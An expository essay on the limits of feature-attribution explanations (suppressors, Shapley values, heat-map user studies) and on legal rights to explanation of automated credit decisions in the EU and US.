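Even a perfect account of how a model responds to its inputs can mislead someone who wants to learn about disease or debt. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model that predicts the disease should subtract the part of a patient's blood pressure that is due to age. The model needs the patient's age to do this, so a correct attribution will mark age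 as influential even though age alone would not help predict the disease.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features:

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n

Suppose a model receives two features, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the signal that determines the label and n is a disturbance unrelated to it. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which equals s. If s is 3 and n is 2, the features are 5 and 2 and the output is 3. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give 5 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. So x₂ gets a substantial score even though it is statistically independent of the label. Such a feature is called a suppressor, and the watermark in Clark and colleagues' pictures of cats and dogs may have been one.

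A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In a more general version, the two disturbances have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of c, and the weights of the best linear model satisfy

w₂/w₁ = −cσ₁/σ₂

If c is 0.9 and the disturbance in the first feature is twice as large as in the second, the ratio is −1.8. A map of the plain gradient would then rank the uninformative feature highest.

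One reply is that the attribution is right about the model and wrong only when someone reads it as a statement about the world. The second feature does lower the model's output from 5 to 3. A developer who wants to know whether the model uses the age field gets the correct answer from the attribution.

Haufe and colleagues think that accepting this defence means giving up most of what people want from explanations. They argue that a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the label, and that checking models, making scientific discoveries and choosing treatments all depend on this property. Gradients, relevance propagation, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all lack it. A common test of faithfulness, which removes features and measures the effect on the output, also lacks it, because removing a suppressor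 makes the output worse too.

This argument is convincing for a doctor who uses a heat map to decide whether to trust a diagnosis. If she knows that age is unrelated to the disease and sees a large score for it, she may reject a good model. The argument is less convincing for a loan applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision, because the decision depends on the model's output whether or not a given feature predicts repayment. It is partly convincing for an auditor who finds a large score for a protected characteristic, because the model does respond to the characteristic but may be using it only to correct another feature.

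Suppressors also make "changing a feature" ambiguous. Editing x₂ in the patient's record from 2 to 3 lowers the output from 3 to 2. If the patient actually gets older and n rises to 3, her blood pressure rises too, so the features become 6 and 3 and the output stays at 3. Attribution methods describe the effect of editing the record. As Sarpong and Commey point out, they describe the effects of real changes only under certain assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions.

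Rudin's advice to use interpretable models does not solve this problem. Even with a model as simple as x₁ − x₂, a reader who sees the weight of −1 can wrongly infer that the second feature indicates that the disease is absent. One remedy, which Haufe and other researchers proposed in 2014, is to score each feature of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output. The suppressor then gets 0 because n and s are independent. But like SHAP with conditional sampling, this method can give a nonzero score to a feature the model never uses.

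Nobody knows how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many methods scored suppressors as important in simulated data designed to contain them, but called their effect on real explanations "hard to estimate".

### Shapley values and relevance

The computer scientists Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. They mean relevance to the model's own output, so saying that an attribution is right about the model does not answer their criticism. They define relevance logically. A set of feature values is sufficient if it guarantees the output whatever values the other features take, and minimal if removing any value would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant if its value belongs to at least one minimal sufficient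 set.

As an invented example, suppose a lender gives everyone with a guarantor a score of 60, and scores everyone else by their debt.

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 60 | 60 |
| No guarantor | 80 | 0 |

An applicant has a guarantor and low debt. Her guarantor is enough to guarantee the score of 60, so her debt is irrelevant.

Suppose a quarter of past applicants fall into each cell, so the average score is 50. If the software adds the guarantor first, the expected score rises from 50 to 60, and adding the low debt then changes nothing. If it adds the low debt first, the expected score rises from 50 to 70, and adding the guarantor then lowers it by 10. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0 for the guarantor and +10 for the low debt, so the irrelevant feature is credited with the entire increase.

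Shapley values can be defended as measuring something other than logical relevance. Among all applicants, those with low debt score 70 on average and those with high debt score 30, so low debt is a favourable fact to someone who does not yet know about the guarantor. Logical relevance also has a weakness, because it is all or nothing. If debt changed the score of people with guarantors by 0.01, it would become relevant to the exact score, and nearly every feature in a neural network has some tiny effect of this kind.

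The defender can also keep the Shapley formula but change what it divides, by setting v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the score of 60 and to 0 otherwise. The guarantor then gets 1 and the debt gets 0, as Huang and Marques-Silva's definition requires. Sarpong and Commey say the choice of v is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution, and this example supports them. But establishing a guarantee requires checking every possible combination of the remaining features, which is very hard for a large network.

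The criticism therefore applies to the usual choice of v rather than to the Shapley formula. It still matters to the applicant, who would probably conclude from her scores that her low debt earned her the 60 points and her guarantor made no difference.

### Whether the decision was wrong

A refused loan applicant who is sure she would have repaid wants to show that the bank made a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that popular explanation methods cannot show this. They distinguish between misjudging the person and misjudging the evidence. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with more than a 60% chance of repaying, and half of all people with this applicant's recorded features repay. Refusing her is correct on the evidence, even if she would have repaid. The refusal would misjudge the evidence only if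 more than 60% of such people repaid and the model's estimate was 60% or lower. An attribution divides the model's estimate among the inputs, but it doesn't show the true share or whether she would have repaid.

The usual argument for explanations is that people can compare them with common sense. If a LIME explanation indicates that a higher income lowers the chance of approval, the applicant can object that this makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues worked out what follows from such a conflict if common sense is right. They considered LIME, counterfactual explanations and Anchors, a method that looks for a few conditions under which similar applicants almost always get the same decision.

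| Explanation | Common-sense rule it conflicts with | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Nearly identical applicants should get the same decision | At least one decision about her or a similar applicant is wrong |
| LIME | A higher income should not lower the estimated chance of repayment | The estimate is wrong for her or some similar applicant |
| Anchors | A very high salary is enough for approval | At least one decision about her or a similar applicant is wrong |

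Suppose the bank refuses someone who earns 39,900 and would have approved her at 40,000. If people with these two incomes deserve the same decision, the bank must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be the approval at 40,000 rather than her refusal.

The conclusion from LIME is weaker still, and it holds only if the linear fit is close enough to the model. An estimate can also be wrong without affecting any decision. If the model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 30% and the true figure is 35%, she falls short of the 60% cutoff either way. The result for Anchors holds only if the two sets of conditions overlap enough. If the bank refuses 95% of similar applicants with a short job history, and more than 5% of all similar applicants have both a short job history and a salary that should guarantee approval, the bank must have wrongly refused some applicants with both.

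Common sense can also be mistaken. A model may be right to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan contract. It may also be right to lower its estimate for people with very high incomes, because such incomes sometimes come from irregular self-employment.

The proofs do not cover SHAP or heat maps, although Freiesleben and colleagues expect the same conclusion to hold for other methods. This is reasonable because none of these methods compares the model's estimate with the truth. An explanation can still be a useful lead, as when heat maps pointed to shortcuts.

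Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The simplest is a mistake in the record. If the bank stored an applicant's income incorrectly and the model approves her with the correct figure, she has a strong case. She needs to see the stored values and have the bank rerun the model, but she does not need an attribution.

An attribution scores only the inputs the model received, so it cannot reveal that a feature is missing. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and early drafts of the essay that the model never received.

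Last, a correctly computed attribution cannot show whether equally good models disagree. Suppose the bank could have used any of 100 equally good models, of which 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. If approval is correct on the evidence, 70 of the models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This gives her a reason to ask for a review, although it does not prove that her refusal was a mistake. All 100 models could also agree and still be wrong.

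A model's owner can also influence what an explanation shows, for example by choosing a favourable baseline or by altering the model so that its attributions change while its outputs stay almost the same.

### Questions an attribution does and does not answer

| Question | Does an attribution answer it? |
|---|---|
| How does this method divide the difference between the output and the baseline's output among the features? | Yes, if the method satisfies completeness and the user knows the baseline |
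| Would a very small change to this feature raise or lower the output? | Yes, if the attribution is the gradient |
| Would a larger change to this feature alter the decision? | Not in general; run the model with the changed value |
| Does a score of 0 mean that the model ignores the feature? | Not in general; vary the feature and watch the output |
| Is the feature related to the disease or to repayment? | No; compare the feature with actual outcomes |
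| Would changing this fact in real life change the outcome? | No; this takes an experiment or knowledge of causes |
| Was this fact enough to guarantee the output? | Not with the usual methods; check every combination of the other features |
| Was the decision wrong? | No; look for errors in the record, missing facts and disagreement among equally good models |

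## Whether heat maps help people judge and predict a model

Researchers have tested whether heat maps help people predict a model's output, notice its errors, and make better decisions with it. A map can help with one of these tasks but not another. For example, a map might make a doctor more likely to accept a model's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran some early experiments of this kind with LIME. They trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and people trusted it less after seeing LIME's explanations. However, the shortcut was obvious, and the model had only two possible outputs.

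### Predicting the output

In a harder test, described in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether the network VGG-16 would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For every photograph, participants could study 12 similar pictures and the network's answers to them. Half also saw relevance propagation maps of those 12 pictures, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were making a prediction about. Each correct prediction earned a bonus of 50 pence.

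People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1%, a difference of less than one photograph in 14. If maps had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. Both groups scored below the 71% that a person would have got by answering "yes" every time, because the network reported the animal, sometimes wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs. Participants could not have known that.

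Participants mostly expected the network to be right. Across both groups, they predicted its answer 79.4% of the time when it correctly found the animal, 46.9% when it reported an animal that was not there, and 36.7% when it missed one. People with heat maps scored 49.2% and 43.8% on those two kinds of error. The groups were the same size, so people without maps must have scored about 45% and 30%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from photographs that the network got wrong, which is where people most need help. This is only suggestive, because it rests on eight photographs and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not support conclusions about each type of error.

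The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of those listed by people with maps were things a map can mark, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline. The figure was 54.6% for people without maps, who mentioned colour and background more often. Focusing on features a map can mark could mislead people, since contrast or lighting may also affect the output. Maps were also of little use for animals the network had missed, because it had found little evidence to mark and the maps were nearly blank.

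*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger online experiment with 1,150 participants and six attribution methods. Each participant completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five pictures with the model's answers and, in most groups, a map of each picture, then predicted the model's answers for seven new pictures without maps. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps that marked the eye-catching parts of a picture without using the model.

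Each person did one of three tasks. The first again used wolves and huskies, with a model that relied on the background. In the second, the model sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by overall shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the network ResNet-50 often confused. In the wolf and fox tasks, half of the model's answers were wrong, so people could not reliably predict them just by recognising the animal. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

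| What participants saw | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Each cell has only about 30 people, so many of the differences could be chance. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map for wolves and huskies. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better for leaves. No method helped for foxes. The unrelated maps did not help on any task, so the gains on the first two did not come just from giving people something extra to look at.

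Colin and colleagues think maps failed to help with the foxes because a map shows where the model's evidence was but not what it was, such as pointed ears rather than broad ones. With wolves and huskies, the location was enough because people could easily see that one background was snow and the other was grass. They tested this explanation by measuring how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when the regions were more similar. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three tasks that also differ in other ways, such as how familiar people were with the subject.

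A method's score on the usual pixel-removal test of faithfulness did not predict how useful its maps were. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the methods that scored best were among the least useful to people. A developer who chooses a method by such a test may therefore pick the wrong one for the people who read its maps. Faithfulness still matters, because participants learned nothing from maps unrelated to the model.

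### Noticing that the model is wrong

Clinicians who use a model have to recognise when not to follow it, and regulators rely on them to do so. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps help them do this. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

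Participants first judged two cases without a model, with 73.0% accuracy, and then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to also see heat maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its maps marked features such as bone density, a sign of age, rather than the lungs.

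| Model | Change in accuracy without maps | Change in accuracy with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who had maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to +7.2. Maps may therefore have undone more than half of the damage, or made it slightly worse. Nobody could rely on them as a safeguard given this result, though it does not prove that they are useless. With the standard model, clinicians who had maps gained an extra 1.5 points, which could easily be chance as well, since the confidence intervals for the gains with and without maps overlap heavily.

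Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the maps obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to notice. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions patients did not have. The experiment was an online survey with fairly young participants (median age 34), and other specialists might have understood the maps better. It also measured diagnoses rather than attention, so it's unclear whether clinicians failed to notice the marked bones or noticed them and followed the model anyway.

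In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether showing people the whole model, which a heat map doesn't do, helps them predict its output and catch its mistakes. They varied the number of features in a simple linear model and whether people could see its weights. In an experiment with 1,250 members of the public, people who saw the weights of a two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising, because anyone can work out the output of such a model with a little arithmetic. But people who could see the weights were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. People who can predict a model may therefore still fail to notice when it is wrong, which also limits how much Rudin's interpretable models can help their users.

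### Making better decisions

The best evidence for heat maps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with help from a model. Radiologists who saw heat maps had an average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without a lesion, of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who didn't. The difference is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3 points). Both groups detected disease at the same average rate, 90.4%, so the benefit was presumably fewer false alarms.

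This result is compatible with Jabbour and colleagues' findings. A lung lesion has a location, so it is easy to check the image and see when a map marks the wrong place. To diagnose heart failure or pneumonia, a clinician has to combine the X-ray with symptoms and laboratory tests, so a marked region is a much smaller part of the evidence. Also, nobody had deliberately biased the radiologists' model.

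Explanations also seem to help doctors who are not radiologists when the AI's advice is correct, according to *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. But a doctor doesn't know in advance which advice is correct, so an experiment also has to include wrong advice.

In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI assistant. The advice was right for six of the X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians got a local explanation, which drew boxes around the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the advice. Others got a global explanation, which compared the patient's X-ray with a typical example of the diagnosis.

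| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The advantage of boxes when the advice was right is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small disadvantage when it was wrong could be, since there were few such cases. If both differences are real, boxes lead to fewer correct diagnoses for patients the model is wrong about, but more correct diagnoses overall as long as the advice is right more than a quarter of the time. No hospital would use a model that did worse than that.

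Boxes helped radiologists only when the assistant's stated confidence was low, and helped the other physicians only when it was high. The physicians did not rate either kind of explanation as significantly more useful than the other, so they may not have realised that the kind of explanation affected their work.

The experiment's design limits what we can learn from it about heat maps in two ways. First, radiologists drew the boxes to imitate a high-performing system, whereas a computed map may be speckled or mark the wrong area. Second, every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes are better than no explanation.

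### Trust

In many studies, researchers ask doctors whether explanations increase their trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one had unclear results. In one of the seven, 70% of pathologists said explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* also reports that physicians' trust tends to rise when a system explains its output.

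Higher trust is good only if the system is trustworthy. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, summarised by Alqaraawi and colleagues, people tried to spot fake reviews with help from a model. Highlighting words in the reviews raised people's trust in the model's predictions, even when the researchers had chosen the words at random. Doctors surveyed by their hospital about a new heat map could therefore respond enthusiastically even if the map contained no information about the model.

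### Why maps do not protect people from errors

One proposed reason is over-reliance, which means following a model even when it is wrong. A map may make advice look well founded, so people check it less. Lai and Tan's result with random highlights is strong evidence for this, because random words give no one a good reason to trust a model more. Bussone and colleagues also found that primary care physicians relied too much on a diagnostic system when it gave a detailed explanation.

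In the experiment with 220 physicians, those who saw boxes scored higher on a measure of unverified trust, whether the advice was right or wrong. The measure is agreement with the advice divided by the time spent on it. Boxes are quicker to read than a second X-ray (an average of 19.0 seconds against 22.7 when the advice was right), so the score would rise even if physicians agreed with the advice no more often.

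Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that people can over-rely on a model even without a heat map. In their experiment, biased predictions alone lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps did not clearly increase the loss, but it did not stop clinicians from following the biased predictions either.

People may also read their own reasons into a map. A bright patch over a lung does not show what the model found there, so a doctor who suspects pneumonia may assume the model detected pneumonia. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* concerns scans used to determine how far a cancer has spread. In its interviews, one type of explanation raised radiologists' confidence in the system when it agreed with what they had seen themselves. It also let them catch errors about individual lesions, but not errors in how the system had reached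 the overall stage.

This mechanism would explain why maps helped with wolves and not with foxes, since people could correctly guess what the model had used in the highlighted area only when that area was the background. It explains Jabbour and colleagues' result less well, because a clinician would be unlikely to see a sign of pneumonia in a patient's collarbones. People can also abandon their assumptions with practice. Springer and Whittaker gave people a system that rated the emotional tone of their writing and highlighted the words it had used. Users thought well of it at first, then realised that it added up scores for individual words and ignored context.

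The third explanation is information overload. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected it when people who could see a model's weights overlooked its large mistakes. The cancer interviews are also consistent with overload, because the explanation that radiologists trusted most took the most mental effort. The evidence is weaker for heat maps. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity by how well a computer could compress it. Simpler maps were more useful for wolves and huskies, but there was no clear pattern for leaves, and complexity could not explain the failure on foxes. Overload also doesn't fit well with the finding that physicians read boxes faster than typical X-rays and performed better with the boxes.

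An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the map while keeping the advice the same. If people over-rely on maps, any map should increase agreement with wrong advice, even one that marks the corner of the image. If people read their own reasons into the map, only one that marks a plausible area should increase agreement. If they are overloaded, a simpler map or more time should help them notice wrong advice. Asking participants afterwards where the map was brightest would show whether they had looked at it.

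### Developers and clinicians

Defenders of heat maps reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong people. They say heat maps are tools for developers, so unsurprisingly a busy clinician can't debug a model from a single picture. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* similarly distinguishes engineers, who want to understand a model's inner workings in order to fix it, from clinicians, who want to know whether its output makes medical sense.

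That article describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of variables. On closer inspection, a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. A developer who discovers this can remove the variable and retrain the model before any patient is affected, but a clinician who sees "priest's visit" next to a patient's risk score cannot tell how much of the score to believe.

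Developers also have better ways to use explanations. They can compare maps for thousands of images, edit an image to test a suspicion, and take as long as they need. Researchers doing this kind of work found that models relied on copyright tags in horse pictures and tokens on X-rays. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* recommends finding the features that contribute most to correct predictions and to incorrect ones, then checking how the two groups differ. It warns that the groups may overlap, which would make the comparison less informative. A clinician with one patient and one map cannot make this comparison.

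In all those cases, however, somebody could recognise the shortcut on sight. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens when the user does not know what to look for. The team added artificial signals to training images, so they could verify which models relied on them, then tested three types of explanation, including attributions. None was effective when the user did not know the signal in advance, and they did worst with signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes indicated that a model depended on a signal when it did not.

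*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a different way to score explanations on the same problem and argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts.

False alarms are a much smaller problem for a developer than for a clinician. Suppose that one model in ten relies on a shortcut, and that heat maps lead people to suspect 80% of those models and 40% of the sound ones. Out of 100 models, people would suspect 8 that rely on a shortcut and 36 that don't, so more than four in five alarms would be false. A developer can test all 44 by editing the suspicious feature and rerunning the model, but a clinician would have to decide, with a patient waiting, whether to disregard a model that is probably sound.

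The defenders are right that a developer can do more with a heat map than a clinician can, mainly because the developer can follow it up with an experiment. But by saying that the maps are really for developers, they give up a large part of what people have claimed for heat maps. Companies also show the maps to clinicians, and if the defenders are right about who the maps are for, a hospital should not count on them to help its staff catch the model's mistakes. The defenders also leave open how often developers find shortcuts they did not already suspect. Colin and colleagues' participants found the snow after a few pictures, but they were members of the public looking at a shortcut that is easy to name. A better test would give professional developers a mixture of sound and faulty models, with and without maps, and measure how many faults they found and how much time they spent on false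 alarms.

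## Explaining an automated decision to the person it affects

The bank that refused applicant B, who has a stable income but high debt, could truthfully explain its decision to her in at least three ways. It could compare her with someone who has an unstable income and high debt, and write that her income added 30 points while her debt made no difference. If it compared her with an approved applicant instead, it would write that her debt lowered her score by 30 points and her income made no difference. It could also give her a counterfactual explanation, that it would have approved her if her debt had been low. The law in both the European Union and the United States entitles people like B to some explanation of a refusal, but the requirements differ.

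### Whether European law contains a right to explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

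This list does not include an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but is not itself binding. Article 15 is binding, but it entitles people only to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could mean a general description of the system.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) cites both sides of the dispute over whether the GDPR creates a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that it does, and Wachter and colleagues replied in 2017 that its binding articles contain no right to an explanation of an individual decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), settled the main question only in 2025, after deciding who would owe an explanation.

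### Who has to explain a score

Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies. The lender could then claim not to know how a score was produced, while the agency could claim that it made no decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved, concerned this arrangement. It was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

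The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by Michalsons) when entering into or ending a contract with the person. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, not just the lender, therefore has to comply with Article 22. The case went back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

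B's bank sends its applications to another company's model and refuses everyone who scores below 60. The bank clearly draws strongly on the score, so B could demand an explanation from the company that runs the model. This helps her because that company, unlike her bank, has the access to the model that most attribution methods need.

A patient's position is less certain. A doctor who reads an X-ray with a network's help normally makes the diagnosis herself, so the decision is not solely automated. A patient could argue that a doctor who nearly always follows the network draws strongly on its output. But the ruling concerned contracts, and courts might not extend it to medicine.

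### CK and the phone contract

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman known as CK a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court and claimed that a trade secret entitled it to disclose nothing more.

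The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight in her score. In October 2019, an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, and the ruling became final. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, concluded that the agency had done enough, although it had added nothing since. CK challenged the City's decision in another court, which saw clear signs that the agency's information was false, since the score it had sent her indicated very good credit standing.

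A court-appointed expert said the agency should disclose at least the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. For example, the agency might treat everyone between 30 and 39 alike. The expert also wanted the agency to give CK a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation.

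### The standard the Court set

In February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. CK can demand an account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The account must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of her data the company used. The company must provide it even if the system is complex.

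The Court's main argument was that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to use their right to contest it effectively. The Court also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch version emphasizes that the information must be useful and the Spanish version that it must be significant, and the Court decided that it must be both.

The Court ruled that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A complete record of a neural network's calculations would therefore not be enough, even if it were accurate. The formula for B's score is short, so a bank that sent it with a worked example might comply.

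In the judgment, the Court also suggests that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This would be a counterfactual explanation, or a series of them. The suggestion is cautious, however, because it concerns profiling like CK's and leaves the decision to the national judges.

### B's letters under the European standard

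The income letter would probably fail. Its numbers are correct for the comparison it makes, but B would conclude that the bank had not counted her debt, although the model used it. The debt letter identifies the obstacle but could lead her to think that the bank had not counted her income. The debt letter might pass if the bank also listed the data it had used, gave the cut-off, and said plainly that it was comparing her with an approved applicant.

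The counterfactual letter comes closest to the Court's hint, but "low debt" is too vague. The model receives only a yes or no on whether a debt is high, so B needs to know the amount at which the bank starts to call it high, which is the kind of interval the Austrian expert asked for. Even then, the letter would describe how the model treats one change to her application, not the procedure as a whole. The safest letter would list both facts about her with the values the bank stored, and give the result she would have received if each had been different. With 20 facts, the bank would have to choose which changes to report, and it could pick ones that are easy to defend.

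To contest the refusal, B should first check whether the bank's record is right. The Court pointed out that a separate part of Article 15 gives her access to her data for this purpose. If the bank wrongly recorded her debt as high, correcting the entry and rerunning the model would raise her score to 80. Either the debt letter or the counterfactual letter would lead her to check this entry, but the income letter would direct her attention elsewhere.

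If the record is correct, none of the letters shows that the refusal was a mistake. B can still ask for a person to review the refusal, and she can give her point of view. The counterfactual letter is the most useful here because it shows her which argument could change the result. For instance, if she can prove that she is about to pay off most of her debt, the reviewer can see at once why that matters.

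### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted CK to have. Austrian law generally denied people access if disclosure would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU found this blanket rule incompatible with the GDPR.

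Under this procedure, the applicant partly depends on others to find out whether an explanation is true. CK had good reason to distrust the agency, but she could only compare its account with the refusal. An authority with access to the model could check the counterfactual letter with a single query. To check the income letter or the debt letter, it would also need to know the attribution method and the baseline. Even if it confirmed that both sets of numbers were correct, it might still have to decide whether the bank had chosen fairly between them.

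A counterfactual also reveals less about the model than a full set of weights does, so a company has a weaker case for keeping it secret. This gives banks a practical reason to prefer counterfactuals, although competitors could learn a good deal about a model by collecting thousands of them.

### Newer rights in credit and high-risk AI

The GDPR's right applies only to solely automated decisions, so a bank could try to avoid it by having an employee consider each application. Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, adopted by the European Union (2023), closes much of this gap. According to Global Relay, whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, consumers can obtain human intervention and a meaningful and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and of how the processing works. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reports that national governments must apply the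 rules from 20 November 2026.

A counterfactual letter alone would probably not be enough, because an explanation of the assessment has to cover B's own case and an explanation of the processing has to cover the system. The letter would also need at least a short description of the facts the model uses and how they work together. An honest description would mention that low debt counts for more when an applicant has a stable income, which B can't learn from either attribution.

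The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000 but excludes mortgages. It would not have helped CK, because its definition of credit also excludes continuing services that customers pay for in instalments as they receive them, and a phone contract is normally such a service.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends further, to decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It could help a mortgage applicant whose bank weighed a model's score alongside other factors, since neither the GDPR's right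 nor the Consumer Credit Directive would clearly cover her.

It is harder to say when she could use it. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may not have moved. But a bank could argue that the right has nothing to apply to until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect. Until a court or the legislator settles this, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

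### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law has a narrower but more practical rule. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her how to get them. It cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score. The lender must notify her of the decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

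*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out any principal reason, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, "length of residence" is acceptable even if the problem was that she had lived at her address too briefly. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

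For B, the word "debt" could therefore satisfy the rule. She would know which entry to check, but not how much lower her debt would have to be. A European bank could hardly meet the standard in CK's case with one word.

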